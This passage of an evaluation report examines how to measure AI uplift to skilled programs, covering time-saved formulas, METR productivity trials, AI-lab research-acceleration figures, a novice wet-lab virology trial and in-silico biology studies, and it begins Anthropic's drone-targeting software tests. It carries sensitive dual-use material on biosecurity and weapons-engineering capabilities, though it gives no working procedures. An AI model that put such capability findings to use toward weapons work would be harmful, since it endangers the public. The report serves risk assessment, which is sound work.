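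The researchers call their framework a schema rather than a chain because the process often loops back or has alternative routes. This makes it hard to define the furthest step reached or to multiply the chances of success along a single path. An evaluator could choose one plausible route and test the tasks along it, but the result would apply only to that route.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested 1,010 prompts on one open model. Fifteen specialists rated 942 of its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety. They also estimated how likely a typical user would be to accept each answer, which is especially relevant to error propagation because a wrong answer does more damage if the user believes it and builds on it. But the specialists rated each answer separately, and nobody had to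 use one as the starting point for the next task.

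## Scoring time and labor saved

Step scores measure whether work is correct. A skilled team would often get it right without AI, so AI would mainly help them finish earlier or with fewer people. Evaluators have to measure time and labor to detect that gain. Times also carry more information than pass/fail results because they distinguish someone who finishes in 10 hours from someone who finishes in 35.

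### Four measures that can disagree

Calendar time runs from the start of a project to its end and includes waiting. Person-hours are the total hours that everyone involved actively works on the project. Cost per accepted output is total spending, including on AI, divided by the number of outputs that pass review. Replacement of a scarce role means people without a rare specialty can use AI to do the specialist's work to the same standard.

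Suppose an engineering firm has to write ten bridge inspection reports. Each report takes 30 hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour and 10 hours of a senior specialist's time at $150 an hour. The firm has plenty of engineers but only one specialist, who can spare 20 hours a week. An AI tool that costs $400 per report cuts the engineer's time to 10 hours, but the specialist needs two extra hours to check each draft.

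| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours per report | 40 | 22 | 45% less |
| Cost per accepted report | $3,000 | $2,700 | 10% less |
| Calendar time for ten reports | 5 weeks | 6 weeks | 20% more |
| Specialist's hours per report | 10 | 12 | 20% more |

With AI, the firm saves almost half the labor but gets its reports a week later, because the specialist is the bottleneck. In the table, reviewers accept every report. If they rejected two of the ten AI-assisted reports, each accepted one would cost $3,375, more than the firm paid per report without AI.

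A tool that halved the specialist's work but didn't help the engineers would save only five person-hours per report, or 12.5%, but the firm would finish all ten reports in two and a half weeks. A program with many staff and few specialists would probably prefer this tool, even though it saves much less labor.

Hours alone cannot measure whether AI has replaced a specialist. If an engineer using AI takes 60 hours to do a specialist's 10-hour task, labor has increased, but the firm no longer has to wait for the specialist. Evaluators can test this by giving the specialist's task to people without the specialty and asking reviewers who don't know who did the work whether they would accept it. Anthropic's crop exercises, which compared generalists with specialists, came close to this design.

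### Net saving on one task

The labor that AI saves on one task is, on average,

Net saving = B − (U + C + e × R)

B is the baseline time, U is the time a person spends using the AI, C is the time spent checking the result, e is the probability of an error that needs fixing, and R is the time it takes to fix one.

Suppose a task takes 40 hours without AI. With AI, it takes 6 hours of use and 8 hours of checking, and an error adds 30 hours of rework. At an error rate of 0.2, the net saving is 40 − (6 + 8 + 0.2 × 30), or 20 hours. At an error rate of 0.8, it is 40 − (6 + 8 + 0.8 × 30), or 2 hours. Above an error rate of about 0.87, the task takes longer with AI than without it.

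The time saved varies widely around the average. At an error rate of 0.2, four tasks in five save 26 hours and the fifth loses 4. A team with a hundred such tasks can therefore count on the average in a way that a team with one urgent task can't.

People also make mistakes without AI, so B has to include their own checking and rework. If an evaluator counts corrections only for the group with AI, the model will look worse than it is.

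In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. These counts don't show how many hours the scientists spent checking. But they suggest that checking time depends on the work, so evaluators should not measure it on easy tasks and assume the same for hard ones.

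The formula assumes that checking catches every error. Suppose it misses a quarter of them. At an error rate of 0.2, there is a 15% chance of an error that is caught and a 5% chance of one that is found only later. If a late repair takes L hours, the net saving is 40 − (6 + 8 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × L), which is 21.5 − 0.05 × L. A late repair of 430 hours would cancel the whole saving. An evaluator who stops timing when the work is handed in would record a saving of 34 hours for a person who skipped checking, more than for a person who checked.

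### Quality, unfinished tasks and tasks that nobody could do before

People can save time by doing a task badly. Evaluators therefore need to set a quality standard before the trial and keep timing until blinded reviewers accept the work. If the AI-assisted work is much better than the standard requires, evaluators can report that separately.

Counts of output are especially unreliable when quality changes. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this increase does not mean that researchers did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, but this estimate assumes that a line of code is as good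 and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with his modeling and conclusion.

Unfinished tasks cause a different error. Suppose ten people work without AI under a 40-hour limit, and six finish in an average of 30 hours while four run out of time. Averaging only the six gives a baseline of 30 hours. Counting the other four as 40 hours gives 34, which is still too low because they would have needed longer. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, treats each of the four times as "at least 40 hours." The median is simpler, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing how long those four would have taken because more than half of the group finished.

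When a task is impossible without AI, there is no baseline time to subtract from. Such tasks may be common. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which describes the development of an AI model, draws on 769 task records from 56 participants, who rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI under the same scope and resource limits. These ratings are opinions, since nobody tried the tasks without AI. Leaving infeasible tasks out of the average would miss some of the largest benefits, while giving them an enormous baseline could produce almost any average. It is better to report their share separately and to ask whether each was impossible for anyone, or only for that team in the time it had.

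### Why people misjudge the time they save

A 2025 trial by METR showed how unreliable people's opinions about time saved can be. Sixteen experienced software developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) later reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. But the developers thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points. On a task that would take 40 hours without AI, they would have believed they finished in about 32 hours when they had really taken about 48.

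The developers used early-2025 tools, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason for caution, because better tools don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the most enthusiastic users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back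 some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

Timing tasks had also become harder, because AI agents can work unattended for long stretches and developers often did something else while they waited. If an agent runs for three hours and its user works on the task for twenty minutes, a single time entry cannot record both the calendar time and the labor.

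People also choose different work when AI makes some tasks faster. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate display of data that would have taken a long time by hand but does little for the project. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

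Speedup figures for the same week of work can differ widely. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 on data displays that would have taken 180 hours without AI. The week's output would have taken 220 hours by hand, so the researcher seems 5.5 times as fast, but the speedup on the original analysis is only 2. If the displays are worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the value of the week's work has risen by only 10%. For a weapons program, the speedup on work it would have done anyway is much more informative than the 5.5.

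Even the survey's estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

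AI companies have relied on similar surveys. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define precisely what it means by such a figure, and suggests that a third party survey and interview the staff.

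Records of what people actually did can replace some of this guesswork. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues use recordings of keystrokes and screens to list the steps in a person's work, and a language model to estimate the steps an average person would have needed without AI. If a task took n steps with AI and would have taken m steps without it, their score is

Offloading score = (m − n) / m

If AI reduces a task from 20 steps to 12, the score is 0.4. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 40 developers in which people with a one-hour limit averaged 0.45 and people with a four-hour limit averaged 0.31. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely on AI more. Both groups rated their mental effort almost the same, so a questionnaire would have missed the difference.

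The score counts steps and ignores their length, so saving a two-minute step raises it as much as saving a two-day one. It also compares everyone with an average person, who would usually need more steps than an expert. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates hours instead. For each change to the code of OpenAI's Codex tool, three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The estimates may be wrong, but they don't depend on the memory or enthusiasm of the person who did the work.

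### Measurements from AI research

AI companies can log their researchers' use of AI in detail, so AI research is currently the best place to see these measures in use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described how the company scores the tasks its researchers hand to agents. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would have taken. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

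OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which can distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) updated the company's figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. The rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at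 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

The net-saving formula can convert a success rate into time saved. Suppose a three-hour task takes 45 minutes to delegate and check, and a person has to start again whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating loses about four minutes per task on average. At 46%, it saves about 38 minutes, and at 79%, about 97 minutes. The 45 minutes is an invented figure, and OpenAI would need to measure the real one to know how much labor its agents save.

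OpenAI's other measures are less direct measures of labor saved. By October, agents were running for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but a slow or wasteful agent would raise this number without producing more. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If a researcher's time cost $200 an hour, the agents would have to save 12 hours of work a day to cover their cost, which is possible only because several can run at once. A government short of specialists with security clearances might pay that much even if a company would not.

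In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. Asking people what they would trade may encourage them to think harder than asking how much faster they feel, but their answers are still guesses because nobody had to make the trade.

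Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, weighting tasks by the human time they take. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. It led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Weighting by time prevents many trivial tasks from dominating the result, but the ratings come partly from Claude itself.

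None of these figures measures whether the whole research program got faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this directly. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months.

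METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level (0.72 of the extra 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it had no comparable company working without AI, so the 80% figure is a judgment. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

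METR also found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If METR's estimate is right, component-level assistance from models has considerably sped up a large technical program that they could not run. This is probably the most relevant evidence so far about weapons programs. AI research is an unusually favorable case, though, since most of the work happens on computers and many experiments give quick results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A weapons program that has to build and test physical objects would have several such bottlenecks.

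Measurements of this kind can also come too late. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But evaluators can measure a rate of progress only after the progress has happened, so if they want advance warning, they also need to measure separate steps.

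### When the result is yield instead of time

A large improvement in one laboratory step may save a lot of time or none. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and scientists carried them out and returned the results. The best version produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original procedure from the same amount of starting DNA. OpenAI did not measure how much time this would save.

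The time saved depends on how many copies a project needs. If one run of the old procedure gives ten copies and the project needs five, a 79-fold improvement in yield saves no time. If the project needs 790, the work falls from 79 runs to one. Even then, the project finishes sooner only if a shortage of copies was delaying it.

A ratio can also look good when the absolute result is poor. A robot carrying out an early version of the improved procedure achieved a 2.1-fold gain over its own baseline, close to the 2.4-fold gain people achieved over theirs. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. A laboratory that looked only at the ratios might conclude that the robot could replace its staff.

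The scientists tested each of many candidates once, then retested the best ones, and many of the apparent improvements shrank. Timing studies also need to repeat the trials that show the largest savings, since some of those savings will be luck.

### Timing weapons experts

None of these studies timed weapons experts at their own work. That would require tasks that are safe to run and to describe. OpenAI's laboratory study is a partial model because it used a harmless experimental system, was limited in scope and took place in a tightly controlled setting. Its procedure also had a clear measure of success, and its experiments took only a day or two. Those features make a study practical, but they also make the task easier to speed up than much of the work in a weapons program.

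A stand-in task has to resemble the real one in the ways that affect time, such as how much expert judgment it needs, how hard errors are to spot and how long they take to fix. A government laboratory could check this by timing its staff on the stand-in and comparing the results with its records of similar real work. The stand-in should also use new data, because a model may have learned from thousands of public examples of a familiar engineering problem and would then save more time on it than on work whose records are secret.

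Letting experts choose their own tasks, as METR did, would work poorly here, because real tasks may be classified and people may hold back the ones they want AI for. METR suggests fixed tasks and shorter, better-paid experiments to address the problem. Evaluators could prepare pairs of similar tasks and have each expert do one with AI and one without, in random order. This compares each expert with themselves, which matters when some are much faster than others. Participants would also need to practice with the model beforehand, or the trial will measure how quickly they learn to use it.

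There may be only a few dozen suitable experts. METR's follow-up covered more than 800 tasks but did not establish whether AI sped up its new participants. A study with ten experts would therefore detect only large savings unless the tasks were short, numerous and very similar. Pooling several kinds of step would provide more data but might average a large saving on one kind with a loss on another.

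Secrecy would also limit what outsiders could check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a weapons laboratory would presumably redact more. METR had secured the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Evaluators of weapons work could ask for the same terms and publish the percentage of time saved on each broad kind of step without describing the tasks.

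## A laboratory trial read by final outcome and by step

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices to test whether AI models would help them with hands-on biology. Hong and colleagues report that people with AI were no more likely to complete the core sequence of tasks than people with only the internet. The AI group did better on most of the separate tasks and on almost every intermediate step, usually by small margins. Whether AI appears useless or modestly useful therefore depends on which measure a reader uses.

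### How the trial worked

The tasks used low-risk materials to model a virology workflow. Participants started with a warm-up task in pipetting. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. A fifth task, RNA quantification, tested whether participants could measure a sample accurately.

Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

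Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which procedures to follow. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, so the trial did not test whether a novice could set one up. Hong and colleagues also point out that participants did the tasks separately, not as one continuous workflow.

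### Final outcomes and separate tasks

The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered before the trial was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

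The results for separate tasks were mostly better. For four of the tasks, the researchers had also registered a milestone.

| Task | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only | Reached milestone, with AI | Reached milestone, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
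| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 18% | 9% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – | – |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned this comparison as supporting evidence. They did not correct for testing four tasks, and a strict correction would have required a P value below 0.0125.

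The AI group did better than the internet group at two of the three core tasks but slightly worse overall, because a smaller share of its successful virus producers completed the whole core sequence. In the AI group, 14 people succeeded at virus production and 12 at cloning, compared with 9 and 14 in the internet group. Only 4 of the AI group's 14 successful virus producers completed the sequence, compared with 5 of the internet group's 9. At the internet group's rate, about eight members of the AI group, or 10%, would have finished.

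There is no obvious reason why AI would spread success over more people in this way, and with numbers this small the pattern may well be luck. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change the result. The trial had too little statistical power to rule out a moderate effect on completion, but its results make a very large one unlikely.

The virus production milestone has a different problem. Ten people in the AI group reached it but 14 completed the task, so at least four met the final standard without passing the supposed halfway point. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, Hong and colleagues lowered the final standard because the amount of material they had supplied made the original too hard to meet. They did not change the milestone. An evaluator who changes one standard in a sequence needs to check that the earlier ones still come before it.

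### Six days or two weeks

The clearest benefit was that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, after 33 days instead of 39 (confidence interval 1 to 11 days). Before learning who had used AI, Hong and colleagues had planned to compare times, but only as an exploratory analysis.

This average covers the roughly 53 days that people had for the task, and in effect it counts anyone who never succeeded as taking all 53. A group can therefore look faster because more of its members succeed, even if none of them work faster. For example, if everyone who succeeds takes 25 days, the average is about 38 days for a group with a 55% success rate and about 34 days for a group with a 69% success rate.

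The gap between the medians is larger. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, while half of the internet group had by day 45. Both figures come from the same data, so a writer could fairly report a gain of six days or two weeks, as long as they said which average they used.

Neither figure measures labor saved, because six calendar days contained about four sessions, or 17 hours in the laboratory, and participants divided those hours among several tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a rough measure of overall efficiency. The two groups' average times for the whole core sequence were almost identical, mainly because so few people in either group finished.

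### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided, after seeing the results, to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the evidence from each task influences the estimates for the others. It also allows for some participants being better than others at every task.

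The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, while the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is more favorable because it also reflects the AI group's better results on other tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps with most laboratory tasks in similar ways, but misleading if AI is good at some tasks and bad at others. The AI group's difficulties with cloning suggest that AI's usefulness may vary in this way.

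The practical effect of a ratio of 1.42 also depends on the starting success rate. It would raise a rate from 12% to 17%, or from 55% to 78%. Hong and colleagues put more emphasis on the top of the interval, which they take as evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply a novice's chances on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

### A lead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and producing a first usable result. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The only exception was the last step of cloning. (A summary by Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.)

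If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of a lead this lopsided would be about five in a million, the same as getting at least 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. But the steps are cumulative, so a person who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts toward the first four. Suppose 64 people start a task with AI but only 48 start without it, and half of those remaining in each group drop out at every later step. That leaves 64, 32, 16 and 8 people with AI, and 48, 24, 12 and 6 without it. The AI group leads at all four steps even though AI helped only with the first.

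Something like this may have happened in the trial, since more people with AI started the tasks. In the cloning task, they also submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the internet group to request the right ones. In a more cautious analysis, which compares how far each person got, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but far weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds.

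The choice of steps also mattered. The two groups reached the registered milestone for virus production at practically the same rate, but that milestone is not among the 22 steps. The step analysis instead uses an easier intermediate result, on which the AI group was ahead. Hong and colleagues call the step analysis exploratory and do not list it among their planned analyses, which is a good reason to register detailed steps in the next trial, with a check for each.

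### Where the AI group went wrong

The cloning task began at a computer, where participants had to choose the right components from a larger set and a method for combining them. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task. If all 56 had a workable plan, the success rate for the hands-on work was 21%, which suggests that a lack of practical skill stopped most of them.

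In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many participants who had requested the correct components had also requested several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore counted what each participant used in their last attempt.

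| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to use AI | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Counting only those people raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 had the wrong components or method and 17 had a workable plan. Choosing the components and method was therefore the larger obstacle, and people could do this at a desk, where a good model should have been able to help.

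This also exposes a weakness in the original step score. Under the original scoring, 93% of the people who requested materials passed the step for choosing the right ones, compared with 55% in the reanalysis. The original check gave credit to anyone whose order included the correct items, even if they had ordered many others too. The reanalysis recoded only the AI group, so it is unclear whether that group would still be ahead at this step if the stricter rule applied to everyone.

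The 41% is probably an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose the wrong components might have failed at the hands-on work anyway. Those who chose correctly may have been more capable or more careful. Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of successes, from 12 to about 25, if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded. It would have made no difference if none of the 31 people with faulty plans could have done the hands-on work.

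The finding still weakens the argument that a lack of hands-on skill held novices back. SecureBio's staff had taken a position on this question before the reanalysis came out. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned against relying on inexperience in the laboratory for security, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis. But the reanalysis's main evidence is a count of what people wrote in their notebooks, which others with access to the notebooks could repeat.

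According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models were also worse at handling badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, because 31 people lost their chance at a step where the advice has since improved. But the prediction is about people and is based on a test of models, and the participants in 2025 did not always use their models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

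In other tests, too, models have recently improved mostly at difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that many existing test questions no longer provide useful information about models. Laboratory trials have trouble keeping up. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million, but he considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

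### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people tasks from eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that provides data and testing for AI developers. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. Several of the models were also used in the Active Site trial, and the rest were from the same generation.

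After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimated that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, which is better to compare with the trial's 1.42. That comparison is still only rough, because answering a question correctly is different from producing a sample that passes inspection. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, advise against directly comparing uplift figures from studies this different.

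Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight problem sets. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 0.28 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for novices without AI and 0.22 for experts without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

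The exception was the longest task, a series of six virology subtasks that could take up to 13 hours. People with AI averaged 0.53 and people without it 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because they had given every participant the most important research paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. With about 15 participants, the result is weak evidence, but it is notable because this task most resembled a whole workflow.

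Many participants would have done better to let the AI do all the work. On a test of molecular biology, people with AI scored 0.25, while the best model working alone scored 0.49. Tests of novices can therefore understate how much a model could help people who know when to rely on it.

In the laboratory trial, whether the model could give the right answer seems to have mattered most, and whether the task involved work by hand may have mattered less. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, which depends heavily on manual technique. Hong and colleagues found that participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often gave wrong answers when cloning required analyzing DNA sequences, an entirely digital step. These details do not fit very well with Chan and colleagues' claim that uplift primarily affects digital tasks.

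### What novices' results can say about experts

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of any scientific result ask what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Both of these studies measured what novices could do with and without AI, and neither gave AI to experts. Righetti accepts that the laboratory trial directly tests only one kind of threat, but he thinks it has lessons for other kinds because models that score well in one field tend to score well in others.

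Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit of AI varied with biology experience. For cell culture, the estimate suggested that more experienced participants benefited less, but it was too uncertain to rule out the opposite. Everyone in the trial was also a novice. Comparing someone who has spent an afternoon in a laboratory with someone who has spent two weeks there provides very little evidence about how much AI would help a person with ten years of experience.

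Some of the benefits to novices would probably disappear for experts. The median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without it in the pipetting warm-up, and three with AI and four without it in cell culture. A technician who gets these tasks right the first time would not benefit from this reduction. Experts would also not need help getting started, and that help seems to account for part of the AI group's lead in the step analysis.

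Experts might benefit more in other ways. An expert is more likely to notice that a model has recommended the wrong component and can ask a more precise question, so bad advice would waste less time. But an expert might already know the right component, in which case the model's advice would save only the few minutes needed to look it up. We can't tell from the novices' results which effect is larger.

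The expert scores in Zhang and colleagues' study also do not show how well experts would do with AI, only that a novice with AI can beat an expert without it. An expert who averages 0.22 on a test clearly has room to improve, but researchers would have to give experts the model to learn whether they accept its correct advice or trust their own wrong answers.

Chan and colleagues suggest that state programs may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a small improvement could matter more given their staff, data and equipment. For example, a novice who halves the time needed for a 100-hour task saves 50 hours, while a program that cuts 2% from 50,000 hours of work saves 1,000. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, and testing planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from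 failure as separate skills.

The evidence about the models applies to experts better than the success rates do, because a wrong recommendation is wrong whoever receives it. Researchers can also put the same decisions to newer models without recruiting participants, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. A trial with experts would be much harder to run. Righetti expects difficulty recruiting teams, defining success for original research and overseeing sensitive work. Such a trial would also have to compare hours spent and quality of work, since most experts would complete a task like cell culture with or without AI.

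## Tests of analysis, design and simulation tasks

Testing a model by itself is much easier than recruiting experts for a trial. In 2026, evaluators published several tests that give a model one technical task and score the result. These tests measure what the model can do, but not how much better or faster a person would work with its help. Their usefulness as evidence of uplift depends on what the evaluators compare the scores with and what the task leaves out.

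| Test | What it measures | Comparison | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone software | Outcomes of simulated flights | Other models | Hardware, materials, human partners, the internet |
| Drone-Bench | Five steps of finding and following a person | Software by people working with AI | Outdoor flight, crowds, high speeds |
| Linking accounts | Accuracy and running time | Estimated reading time | People doing the task, checking |
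| RNA design | Predictions and designs | 57 skilled people | Laboratory work, longer projects |
| Virus-shell prediction | Predictions | An existing program | People, laboratory work |
| Protein design | Designs that work in a laboratory | Typical success rates | Later stages of development |

### Software for a simulated drone

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports the most direct tests of weapons engineering. In each of three tests, a model wrote control software for a small simulated drone. It flew the drone, received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a test flight, revised the software and tried again, up to a fixed number of launches. The simulator measured the outcome, such as how close the drone came to its target. Conditions changed from launch to launch so that no model could memorize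 one scenario, but every model faced the same set of conditions.

In the first test, the drone had to reach a vehicle. Each model had 540 launches, with five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings. In the second test, the drone had to drop payloads on a target, and a flight succeeded if the median miss was within five meters. Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. The other four models are Anthropic's.

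| Test and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a vehicle, easiest setting | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reaching a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Dropping payloads, easiest setting | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Dropping payloads, hardest setting | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

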